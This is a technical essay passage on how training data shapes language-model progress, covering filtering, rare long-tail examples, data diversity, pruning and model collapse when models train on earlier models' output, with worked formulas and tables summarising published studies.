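The choice of measure can reverse a result. One of the recipes, NeoX, scored below GPT-2 on the tests at the largest budget, but it was better than GPT-2 at predicting held-out text from an educational web collection. Patel and Han suspect noise in the test scores.

Gundlach and colleagues measured progress by prediction error and credited most of the progress up to 2023 to two changes that help most at large scale. They cited an estimate from other work that better data brought at most a threefold gain, but left it out of their total because it was so uncertain. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate, and data selection might explain part of that gap. But the 22,000-fold estimate is also based on prediction error, measured on two standard text collections. Better training data can raise test scores without making a model much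 better at predicting those collections, so neither study provides much evidence of how far better data improved performance on tasks.

The NanoGPT contest also shows how much people can gain without better data. Contestants try to train a model to a fixed prediction error on FineWeb, a collection of web text, as fast as they can. According to METR (2026), they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026 by changing the network design, the training procedure and the low-level code. Part of this 31-fold gain comes from using the chips better, which saves time but doesn't reduce the number of operations. Two analyses that METR cites estimate that the operations needed have fallen 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year since the original GPT-2, still well above the 1.24-fold that Patel and Han found for recipes.

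Test scores have the opposite weakness, because developers can choose text that resembles the test. Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) did this on purpose in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. They ranked web pages by their similarity to practice questions from ten benchmarks and trained on the top tenth. Training on the whole collection, which earlier filters had already cleaned lightly, would take 4.7 times as much compute to reach the same scores. The multiple was lowest (1.8) on a test of what pronouns refer to and highest (10.4) on easy science questions.

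The improvement was partly specialisation. On 39 other benchmarks, the model trained this way scored 44.2, while a model trained with a standard quality filter scored 46.3. The classifier behind UltraFineWeb is designed to select pages that raise results, so some of the 12-fold gain in the crossed experiment may also be specialisation, though nobody has measured how much.

Comparisons between finished models seldom show whether a gain came from data or methods. A critic of Byrnes, in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, points to DeepMind's Gopher from 2021, which matched two model families from 2023 on a test of everyday reasoning with about a tenth of the compute. Gopher used no distillation or data aimed at benchmarks, so the critic sees this as evidence of large gains from methods. Byrnes replies that Gopher trained on about 20 times as much text from books,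 which could explain its lead just as well. Both agree that an undisclosed advantage in method is possible.

### Better models also make better data

Developers increasingly use models to produce and select training text, which makes it hard to separate the contribution of data from that of algorithms. Nemotron-CC, one of the collections that Mizrahi and colleagues used, contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are a model's rewordings of web pages. Selection also takes compute. Mizrahi and colleagues trained over 500 models to compare their data sets. If a strong model rewrites a page and a weaker one learns more from the new version, the whole gain would be counted as a data improvement in an experiment like Patel and Han's, even though the rewriting required earlier progress in algorithms and compute.

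This dependence may matter more for compounding than the exact division does. Patel and Han relay the argument that much past data work was trying a data set on a small model and keeping what helped, which automated researchers could do too. Ho adds that a shortage of training compute might hold back data improvements less than it holds back algorithms that work best at scale. He can imagine a feedback loop based on better practice environments for post-training, but he doesn't know how far it would go, and data improvements could also depend on scale.

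### Filtering as a one-time gain

A good filter can help every later model, but developers can remove the same bad pages only once. Most of the data sets that Patel and Han compared were selected from a single source, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Patel and Han describe this as using up a finite stock. In the savings account analogy, a better filter would be a deposit that stays in the balance but does not raise the interest rate.

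The benefit of filtering training data may shrink as compute grows. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1 and 50.4 percent of it. They trained models of various sizes on each version and on the unfiltered sample for as long as that helped, repeating the text where necessary. With little compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. But with enough training, models of at least 330 million parameters predicted text from three cleaner collections better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the filtered versions.

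Filters are still useful today. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and extrapolated to a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion. They estimate that training on the whole collection would overtake training on the pages kept by one common filter at around $10^{30}$ operations, some 2,000 times the compute of the largest pretraining run they cite. This estimate extrapolates far beyond their experiments and assumes that the rejected pages are mostly harmless. Pages that state falsehoods in the style of reliable ones could do lasting damage, although a brief search of the archive found far more pages supporting the correct answers to exam questions than contradicting them.

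Other evidence on this point conflicts. Mizrahi and colleagues found that the best share of text to keep rises from 3 percent at $10^{20}$ operations to an extrapolated 30 percent at $10^{23}$. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend after allowing for noise, and attributes the difference to that extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$ operations in which most older web collections were within threefold of one another, while the newest had a claimed gain of tenfold. Careful selection therefore still seems to help at ten to a thousand times Patel and Han's largest compute budget, but its value for a leading model is unknown.

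New text from experts and new practice tasks would not run out in the same way, but developers have to keep paying for them. Progress from that source would add up steadily rather than compound, unless better models made the data cheaper to produce.

### More text, cleaner text and more varied text

"Better data" can mean more text, cleaner text or more varied text, and most of these experiments change at least two of these at once. The crossed experiment is a weak test of quantity, because by the 20-to-1 rule its largest runs needed only about 6 billion tokens and OpenWebText already has 9 billion. The far greater size of the later collections could hardly help, so the 12-fold gain must come mainly from what the text contains. That includes how clean it is, which subjects it covers and how closely it resembles the tests.

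Filtering experiments come closest to isolating the effect of cleaner data, but filters also reduce the amount and variety of text. One of the five filters Mohri and colleagues tried keeps only pages in English, which make up 28.2 percent of the sample. When the unfiltered sample gives better results than the filtered ones, its greater size or variety could be the reason.

The closest thing to a test of variety in the crossed experiment is the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including medical papers, program code, patents and parliamentary debates. Its makers put more effort into diversity than into filtering, and it did much worse than OpenWebText. Patel and Han are not surprised, because the test questions are in ordinary English prose, to which patents and code may contribute little. The result therefore reflects the choice of tests more than the value of variety. Patel and Han also expect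 the Pile to overtake OpenWebText at larger scales because it has more text.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson et al., 2025) compares 25 data sets that differ in their mix of sources, deduplication and filtering. Changing the mix alters both the variety and the subject matter of the data, so a better score could come from sources that suit the tests rather than from greater variety.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of variety. They are evidence that better data produced a large part of past gains, at least in small models, but they give no estimate of how much harm a loss of variety would do. To estimate that, researchers would have to keep the amount and cleanliness of the text fixed, change only how varied it is, and test the model on rare cases as well as common ones.

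## What do rare and varied examples add to what a model learns?

A few words, facts and situations appear constantly in text, but many others rarely do. If a model learns the common ones first, further data helps mainly by supplying rarer ones, so steady improvement depends on them. Researchers have turned this idea into a simple mathematical model that can be used to calculate the effect of losing the rare examples.

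### Learning in order of frequency

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studied about the simplest learner imaginable. Suppose it has to name birds. It memorises the name of every species it is shown, and it fails on any species that it has never seen. If $p_i$ is the share of sightings that belong to the *i*th most common species, the expected error after *T* training examples is

$$\text{error} = \sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)^T$$

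Each term is the probability that species *i* never came up in training and then comes up in the test.

Hutter assumes that frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies roughly do, so that $p_i$ is proportional to $1/i^{b}$. The smaller *b* is, the more of the sightings belong to rare species. After *T* examples, the learner has probably met every species with a frequency above about 1/*T*, which means roughly the first $T^{1/b}$ of them. The species beyond any rank *r* make up about $r^{-(b-1)}$ of all sightings. Setting *r* to $T^{1/b}$ gives

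$$\text{error} \approx T^{-(1-1/b)}$$

With *b* = 2, four times as much data halves the error. The learner will have encountered most of the 80 most common species after 10,000 sightings, and most of the 8,000 most common after 100 million.

Hutter wanted to explain why neural networks improve so slowly with more data. A model with a finite number of things to learn should improve faster than real networks do, but an endless supply of rare items can produce the slow learning curves researchers observe. However, his learner cannot generalise, so seeing a thrush teaches it nothing about a blackbird. Item frequencies that fall off much faster than a power law also produce a power-law learning curve, though a steeper one, so the shape of the curve does not prove that the data have a long tail.

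### From facts to skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to skills in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that predicting text requires many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, which they call quanta, such as a fact about physics or a method for adding four-digit numbers. They also assume that a network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, that it learns the most frequently used quanta first, and that the frequencies follow a power law. If each quantum takes a fixed number of examples to learn, error falls with the same exponent as in the bird example. The model would also explain why some abilities appear suddenly while the average error falls smoothly, since the average combines a very large number of small jumps.

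Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network has to determine whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones is odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies follow a power law with *b* = 1.4. As the training set grew from 10,000 to 5 million examples, small networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, and they learned most of them fairly abruptly.

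The evidence from language is weaker. Across seven Pythia models, some predictions improved abruptly at one model size, but most improved gradually over several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that several quanta contribute to each of those gradual predictions, an explanation that makes the theory harder to refute. They also sorted predictions into apparent skills and found that the skills' frequencies roughly matched the theory, though they call this result tentative.

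Later work has supported parts of the account and questioned others. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), it predicts well how error falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast error falls with training steps. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers can identify quanta only after the fact, that the quanta they identify often do not correspond to recognisable skills, and that the theory treats skills as independent. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill. If so, skills are not always independent, and a loss of variety could harm a skill even when all of its own examples remain.

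A different theory suggests the tail may not be needed. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies artificial data in which rules combine small features into larger ones, somewhat as letters form words and words form phrases. When a model learns to sort examples into classes, power-law frequencies determine how fast error eventually falls, as in Hutter's model. But when it learns to predict the next token, error follows a power law even if all features are equally common, and making some rare does not change the long-run rate. Since language models predict tokens, the tail may be only one of several reasons they keep improving.

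### What a missing tail costs

*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) calculates how Hutter's learner performs when rare cases are missing from its training data but still appear in the test. The paper is about training data written by AI, but the same calculation applies if a filter removes the rare cases or people stop recording them.

Suppose the bird learner trains on a photo archive that covers only the *k* commonest species. However many photographs it studies, it will fail on every species beyond rank *k*, and those make up about $k^{-(b-1)}$ of the birds outside. The error becomes approximately

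$$\text{error} \approx T^{-(1-1/b)} + k^{-(b-1)}$$

More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error approaches a floor. Take *b* = 2 and an archive of 1,000 species. The commonest species then accounts for 61 percent of sightings and the 1,000th for about one in 1.6 million. Summing the exact frequencies gives these errors:

| Training examples | Error with all species in training | Error with only the 1,000 commonest |
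|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.69% | 0.69% |
| 1 million | 0.069% | 0.079% |
| 100 million | 0.0069% | 0.061% |

At 10,000 examples the cut makes no visible difference, because a learner that has seen only a hundred or so species would fail on nearly all the missing ones anyway. The cut begins to matter when *T* reaches about $k^{b}$, which is 1 million here. At 100 million examples, the cut multiplies the error by almost nine.

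Short experiments can therefore miss damage that appears only at scale, even if they test the learner only on rare cases. On a test of only the missing species, a learner trained on 10,000 examples drawn from all the species would get about 0.2 percent right, and the learner trained on the archive would get none. With 100 million examples, the first would get 89 percent right and the second would still get none. Patel and Han's small-scale comparison of old and new data sets could easily have missed this kind of loss.

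The floor depends heavily on *b*. For the learner to improve with data as slowly as Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that language models do (an exponent of 0.37), *b* must be about 1.58. Cutting everything beyond rank 1,000 then leaves an error of about 1.4 percent, more than 20 times the error with *b* = 2. That figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows how well the bird model describes language.

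Rare cases might also become rarer without disappearing. Error then has no floor, but reducing it takes more data. In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, error falls as $T^{-(b-1)/b'}$, where *b′* describes the training data's steeper drop in frequency from common to rare cases. If *b* is 2 and *b′* is 3, halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested the prediction by training models to find the greatest common divisor of two random whole numbers. The frequencies of the answers follow a power law with *b* = 2. The answer is 1 in about 61 percent of cases, 2 in 15 percent and 100 in only 0.006 percent. They trained one Transformer on 300,000 examples and used its answers to train others. The later models gained less and less from additional data, and they failed to learn some divisors that a model trained on the original data had learned.

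A small amount of complete data can remove the floor on error, at least for tasks where each question has a single correct answer. If 1 percent of the examples come from the full range of cases, error eventually starts falling again at the old rate, but reaching a given level of error takes about 100 times as many examples.

### Rare facts in real models

Language models seem to learn facts roughly in proportion to how often they occur in the training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and over 55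 percent when there were about 10,000. The count is rough, since in a sample of 300 questions with one relevant document each, only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question.

On a second set of questions, people who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare things are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to selected questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on the rarest ones, because the first model had already got most of those wrong. Hutter's model likewise predicts that deleting rare material has little effect until a model is good enough to have learned from it.

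The models in this study date from 2022 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. More recent work still finds that more data helps models with rare cases. In *LongTail-Swap* (2025), models trained on 100 million words handled the rarest words better than models of the same size trained on 10 million. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue that common evaluations obscure how models perform on rare knowledge.

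Kandpal and colleagues doubt that adding more sources would help much. They ranked the questions by number of relevant documents in each of five large text collections, and the rankings agreed closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Facts that are rare in one collection are generally rare in the others, so they remain rare when the collections are combined. Enlarging the model also looked impractical, since they extrapolated that good accuracy on rare questions might take a quadrillion parameters, over 5,000 times as many as BLOOM has. Letting the model look up documents when it answers worked better. It then needs to memorise fewer rare facts, although someone must still have written them down.

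### Changing variety while the amount stays fixed

The clearest experiments that change the variety of the data but not the amount use small artificial problems.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) asked how many different tasks a model must see before it can solve new ones, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task is defined by eight hidden numbers. Each example of a task has eight inputs and an output, which is the sum of the inputs weighted by the hidden numbers, plus some noise. The model sees a sequence of up to 16 examples and has to predict the outputs. Every model trained on 128 million such sequences, but the number of distinct tasks varied.

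With up to about 64 tasks, the models did well on those tasks and badly on new ones, as if every problem had to be one from their training. With more tasks they began to generalise, and their behaviour changed qualitatively between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that threshold, training on more sequences per task pushed the model further towards the tasks it had memorised. Above it, more sequences improved performance on new tasks. The threshold rose with network size, so larger models may need more variety before they stop memorising, although this result covers only one simple kind of problem.

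When the total amount of data is fixed, adding tasks leaves fewer examples of each. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) used a different set of artificial problems and varied the number of tasks while keeping the data per task constant. The models kept relying on memorised tasks even as the number of tasks grew. Reducing the data per task ended memorisation, and adding tasks had an effect only by lowering that amount. Some of the benefit credited to diversity may therefore come from giving the model too few examples of each task to memorise it.

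A developer can also spread a fixed amount of data too thinly. If each skill takes ten examples to learn, 10,000 examples can teach at most 1,000 skills, and spreading them evenly over 5,000 skills would teach none. Real thresholds are less sharp, but *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports abrupt changes in how much models learn from a small body of facts as its share of the training mix changes.

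In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) studied variety in how a text presents a fact. They trained small Transformers on 100 artificial facts, each a pair of symbols, embedded in 50-token sequences. Ten templates determined what the surrounding tokens looked like and where the fact appeared. Each fact occurred in one to nine of the templates, and training lasted equally long in every case.

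All the models learned to recall the facts in familiar templates. Some models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates failed to recall the facts in unfamiliar ones, and no amount of further training on the same data helped. Whether this happened depended on how the templates differed. Models trained on highly varied data did worse at first but later overtook the others, while intermediate variety worked best when training was short. A brief experiment could therefore underestimate the value of variety even when nothing is missing from the data.

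A good solution was still possible for these networks with the narrow data. Behnia and colleagues took a model trained on varied data and transplanted the parts that convert tokens to and from internal representations. The rest of the receiving network could then learn to generalise from the narrow data. At least in this small setting, a later model could inherit some of the benefit of earlier variety.

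Experiments with natural language give less clear results. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, trained small models on 100,000 words recorded in the homes of 1, 3, 10 or 18 young children. On new recordings pooled from all the homes, going from 1 child to 18 lowered the prediction error by about 0.36 bits per word, which means the models gave the correct words roughly 28 percent more probability. But scores on a grammar test showed no clear trend.

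Much of the gain in prediction came from a closer match between the training and test data. Similarity in word frequencies explained more of the variation than the number of children did. Each single-child model also predicted speech from its own child's home better than speech from other homes. About 95 percent of that advantage came from words that had not appeared in the model's training data, which made up 6 percent of the words tested. A model trained on one home's speech lacks the names and words for objects used in other homes, but it can apparently learn as much grammar there as anywhere else. *Baby Scale* (2026), an earlier study that also used recordings from children's homes, found that pooling more families while keeping the amount of text fixed helped on some tests but not others.

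Varied examples seem to help most when they vary in the same way that new cases will. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), for example, varying the objects in eight practice tasks helped most with new objects, and varying the scenes helped most with new scenes.

Some evidence also suggests broader benefits. *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* trained French models with equal compute on similar amounts of text, chosen either for diversity or at random. The models trained on diverse text scored up to 10 points higher on some tasks. Yet even random selection could discard up to 94 percent of the original text without lowering performance, so much of the collection was redundant at this scale. *From Macro to Micro* (2025) compared post-training sets of 10,000 to 30,000 examples. Larger sets generally gave better results, but some smaller,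 more varied sets beat larger, more uniform ones.

### Pruning the common and the rare

If so much data is redundant, developers might do better with less of it. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, point out that lowering a model's error from 3 to 2 percent can take ten times as much data, because most additional examples repeat what the model has already learned. In the bird example with *b* = 2, 10,000 random sightings include only about 140 species, so one photograph of each species would teach the learner exactly as much as all 10,000 sightings.

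Sorscher and colleagues worked out a theory of such pruning for a very simple classifier. They ranked the training examples by difficulty and kept only some. When data were plentiful, keeping the hard examples worked best. If pruning also became stricter as the original collection grew, error fell exponentially with the number of examples kept. When data were scarce, keeping the easy examples worked better, since a model that hasn't learned the basics gains little from exceptions. Experiments with image classifiers showed the same switch and signs of the faster improvement.

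These results, often cited as evidence that careful selection matters more than volume, are compatible with rare examples being important, because the best strategy when data is plentiful is to discard common and easy examples. Pruning also reduces the amount of training but not the amount of data collection, since somebody still has to gather the 10,000 sightings to find the 140 species. For a developer with little data, though, the theory favours discarding the unusual examples first.

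Pruning has been harder in practice. Most of the ten ranking methods that Sorscher and colleagues tried on ImageNet, a large image collection, did poorly. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score examples individually generally fail when they keep 30 percent of the data or less, so they cannot produce the predicted faster improvement.

For text, the evidence on heavy selection is mixed. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that training for up to ten passes over a strictly filtered collection could beat a single pass over the original collection, which was ten times larger. In their experiments, quality mattered more than the variety in the discarded nine tenths. But *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* concludes that filters are useful mainly for removing bad text in bulk, and that very small "golden" sets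 lack diversity. Quality filtering can also weaken a model on a particular subject. In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), models trained on quality-filtered web pages predicted program code worse than models trained on pages chosen for diversity. Adding a varied selection of code to the filtered pages gave the best overall result.

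Unusual text is often just noise, which does not extend what a model can learn. Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to a sample of web text: made-up words of random letters, and real documents with their words shuffled. Both raised the prediction error of a 15-million-parameter model. The harm shrank as models grew, and with long enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with most amounts of the shuffled documents than with none. Shuffled documents still show which words belong together, such as "France" and "Paris", while random letters do not.

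Filters that score pages by predictability can discard rare but valuable pages along with junk. Mohri and colleagues' results suggest that a large model with enough training can learn from both without doing worse, while a small model may do better if both are removed.

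## What happens when models are trained on the output of earlier models?

Rare examples can be filtered out, but they can also disappear through model collapse, when each model learns from the output of the one before. Researchers disagree about what counts as a collapse.

### How errors build up

The best-known account of the process is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), which traces it to three kinds of error. The main one comes from finite samples, which leave out some rare cases by chance. The second comes from models that are too limited to represent the data accurately. For example, a single bell curve fitted to the heights of a group of toddlers and adults will peak at a height that hardly anyone in the group has. The third comes from imperfect training, which may settle on a poor solution even when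 the model could represent a better one. These errors sometimes cancel out, but more often they grow, because each model learns its predecessor's mistakes.

Finite samples are enough to cause the problem. Suppose a model learns from 10,000 bird sightings, reproduces the frequency of every species exactly, and generates 10,000 new sightings for its successor, which does the same. A species with a single sighting has a 37 percent chance of being absent from the next set. After that it can never return, because no later model has seen it. The chance that a species has disappeared depends heavily on how common it was to begin with:

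| Sightings in the original 10,000 | Gone after 1 generation | Gone after 10 | Gone after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | practically 0% | practically 0% | 14% |

Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare cases early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and is often much less varied, as when the bird model eventually outputs only one species.

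Total collapse may be very distant. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the expected number of generations before it happens grows in proportion to the number of training examples. They calculate that with roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before they noticed anything. But individual species can disappear from the data much sooner. A species with one sighting has the same 37 percent chance of vanishing in the next generation whether the set contains 10,000 sightings or 10 billion.

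### Copying a bell curve

The same thing happens to a model that is a single bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. The curve's mean is its centre, and its variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Each generation draws *n* numbers from the previous curve and fits a new curve to them.

The obvious way to estimate the variance is to add up the squared distances from the sample's mean and divide by *n*. This gives too low a figure on average, because the sample's own mean lies closer to the sampled numbers than the true mean does. The expected variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/*n* in each generation, so after *t* generations it is

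$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{t} \times \text{original variance}$$

With *n* = 100, about 37 percent of the variance remains after 100 generations. With *n* = 10,000, about 99 percent remains.

Statisticians can correct this bias by dividing by *n* − 1, and Shumailov and colleagues use the corrected estimate in their theorem. If many chains of models start from the same curve, their average variance then stays at its original value. But the variance in each chain still approaches zero with probability 1, because the random errors multiply. A fall of 50 percent followed by a rise of 50 percent, for example, leaves 75 percent of the original. In a typical chain with *n* = 100, about 36 percent of the variance remains after 100 generations, while a few chains with very large variances keep the average from falling. The centre of the curve also drifts, because each sample's mean is slightly off.

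The bird model and the bell curve both assume replacement, in which each generation trains only on the previous generation's output. The *Nature* article originally misstated this assumption, and Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) corrected it in *Author Correction*. Developers keep their old data, so the theorem does not directly describe what they do.

### Experiments with text and faces

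Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125M, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity on such text from 115 to 34, which means its predictions became about as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, used the model to generate the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next generation on the output.

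By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The output of later models became narrower, with more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but it also contained some new errors that the first model would never have produced.

The size of the decline is less clear. The article gives the loss without any original data as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is hard to reconcile with a starting perplexity of 34. Schaeffer and colleagues read the chart in an earlier version as showing that perplexity rose, then partly recovered and settled 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. The decline was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original text.

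Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which may have made the results worse. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling at random, so it discards unusual wording even when the model has learned it well.

Image generators can also deteriorate. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023), Sina Alemohammad and others repeatedly trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on portraits, adding synthetic portraits to the real ones rather than replacing them. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off.

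### Keeping the old data

The main reply to these findings is that developers don't discard existing data after training a model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing earlier data with accumulating it, so that each generation trains on the original data plus everything that earlier models have produced.

The difference is easiest to work out for linear regression, which estimates how strongly each of several inputs affects an output. Each fitted formula generates a new batch of answers, with fresh random noise, for the next generation to learn from. Under replacement, every generation adds as much error as the first, so the error after ten generations is ten times as large. Under accumulation, the *i*th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the data. Its noise therefore shifts the estimate by only 1/*i* as much, which adds 1/*i*² to the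 squared error. After *n* generations, the error relative to the first generation is

$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^{2}} \;<\; \frac{\pi^{2}}{6}\approx 1.645$$

Accumulation also makes the training set larger, which might by itself explain the benefit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore considered a third arrangement, in which each generation trains on an equally large set that comes entirely from the latest model. The error still grows without limit, though slowly:

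| Generation | Replacement | Growing sets from the latest model only | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Larger training sets alone prevent most of the error that replacing the old data would otherwise cause over 100 generations, but the error stays below a fixed limit only if the old data is kept.

Experiments with language models gave similar results. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of 470 million tokens of very simple children's stories, starting from scratch in each generation. Under replacement, prediction error rose at every model size they tried. Under accumulation, it stayed the same or fell slightly. As in the regression, larger purely synthetic datasets slowed the rise in error but did not prevent it. Error under replacement also rose faster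 at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model favour its most probable tokens, which supports the suspicion about beam search. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of losing the variety of human writing.

The results for other kinds of data are less reassuring. A model that generates the shapes of molecules held steady over eight generations of accumulation. But when Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a face generator on photographs of celebrities, error rose even under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generator still varied major features of the faces, but it seemed to stop producing details such as glasses. Rare features can therefore disappear even when keeping the old data limits the average error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite another group's differently designed experiment,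 which used much less data and in which quality fell quickly despite accumulation.

In the regression, accumulating synthetic data raises the error only a little above the first generation's, but far above what the same amount of real data would give. The tenth generation trains on ten times as much data as the first and still makes 1.55 times the error. If all that data had been real, the error would have fallen to about a tenth of the first generation's, so the model makes about 15 times the error it could have made.

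### A fixed share of synthetic data

This missing improvement is the subject of the main counter-reply. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, did not follow a long chain of models. They asked what happens when a training set keeps growing but a fixed share of it is synthetic. For linear regression with plenty of data, they found approximately

$$\text{error} \approx \sigma^{2}\,\frac{d}{n} + p^{2}c^{2}$$

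Here *n* is the number of training examples, *d* is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, and *σ*² is the amount of noise in the answers. *p* is the synthetic share, and *c*² is the average squared difference between synthetic and real answers, ignoring noise. More data shrinks the first term but not the second.

The floor exists because training on more examples averages out random noise but not errors that the answers share. If a tenth of the answers are wrong in the same way, the model's estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the wrong answer, however many examples it is trained on.

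Dohmatob and colleagues stress that even a 1 percent share of synthetic data can produce such a floor, but how much the floor matters depends on its height. Suppose *σ*² and *c*² are both 1. If 10 percent of the data is synthetic, the floor is 0.01, and the two terms are equal at 100 examples for each quantity to be estimated. Adding more data after that can at most halve the error. If 1 percent is synthetic, the floor is 0.0001, and the two terms are equal at 10,000 examples per quantity.

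Giving the synthetic examples less weight lowers the floor but removes it only if their weight falls to zero. The theory defines synthetic data as any data that differ from the real data used in the test, so a textbook error that thousands of people copied would have the same effect. Conversely, the floor disappears if a model's answers are as accurate as real ones.

The experiments support part of the theory. On a standard collection of handwritten digits, small networks improved more slowly as the synthetic share rose, and eventually stopped improving. Dohmatob and colleagues also trained a language model with 124 million parameters on mixtures of simple stories, some from the original collection and some generated by an earlier model of the same size. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed its progress. The researchers expected its progress to plateau with more data, but did not observe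 this.

Larger models may be no less vulnerable to the harm of training on synthetic data. When trained only on synthetic stories, models with more layers did better than smaller ones up to about 10 billion tokens, but worse beyond 30 billion. This fits the theory, in which a large model can learn the errors in synthetic data more thoroughly. But the largest model tested had only 204 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about models thousands of times as large.

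### What counts as a collapse

Both sides can be right because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term for error that grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues use it when more data stops helping. The formula for regression under accumulation is consistent with both positions. Error stays between 1 and 1.645 times its first value, so it doesn't grow without limit, but the additional data don't bring it below where it started.

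Schaeffer and colleagues went through 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, often more than one in the same paper. Results already described can illustrate most of them:

| Definition of collapse | Example |
|---|---|
| Average error rises catastrophically | Researchers have no agreed threshold |
| Average error rises at all | StyleGAN2, whose distance from real portraits doubled and then levelled off |
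| Average error grows without limit | Linear regression under replacement |
| Variance falls towards zero | The repeatedly copied bell curve |
| Error falls more slowly as data grow | The small language model trained on mixed stories |
| Whole groups in the data merge or vanish | A face generator under replacement, which ended with one type of face |
| Rare cases vanish | The face generator under accumulation, which stopped producing glasses |
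| Output appears that does not fit the real data | The list of jackrabbits |

Alemohammad and colleagues called the StyleGAN2 result a collapse because quality had fallen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same chart as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse, because the decline had stopped.

The definitions can also describe separate effects within a single proof. In the theorem about bell curves, the expected distance between the copied curve and the original grows without limit while the copy's variance shrinks to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the centre of the copied curve drifts ever further away, not because the variance shrinks.

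The definitions that concern slower improvement and rare cases matter most to whether AI progress compounds. A model could avoid every form of runaway decline and still gain less from each new batch of data. As with the learner trained on data without the tail, the slowdown might not be visible until the model was good enough to have benefited from what was lost.

### One real data point

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) studies exponential families, a broad class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the coin toss. It finds that adding a single real data point in each generation can prevent collapse in these models, even if the model generates an unlimited number of its own. *Physical Review Letters* published a later version of the paper in May 2026.

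Suppose a model estimates a coin's chance of landing heads from 1,000 tosses, simulates 1,000 tosses at that rate, makes a new estimate from the results, and keeps repeating this. The estimate goes up and down at random until the model happens to simulate 1,000 heads or 1,000 tails. From then on, it can only produce that side. If every round also includes one toss of the real coin, the other side will eventually turn up, and the model can produce both again.

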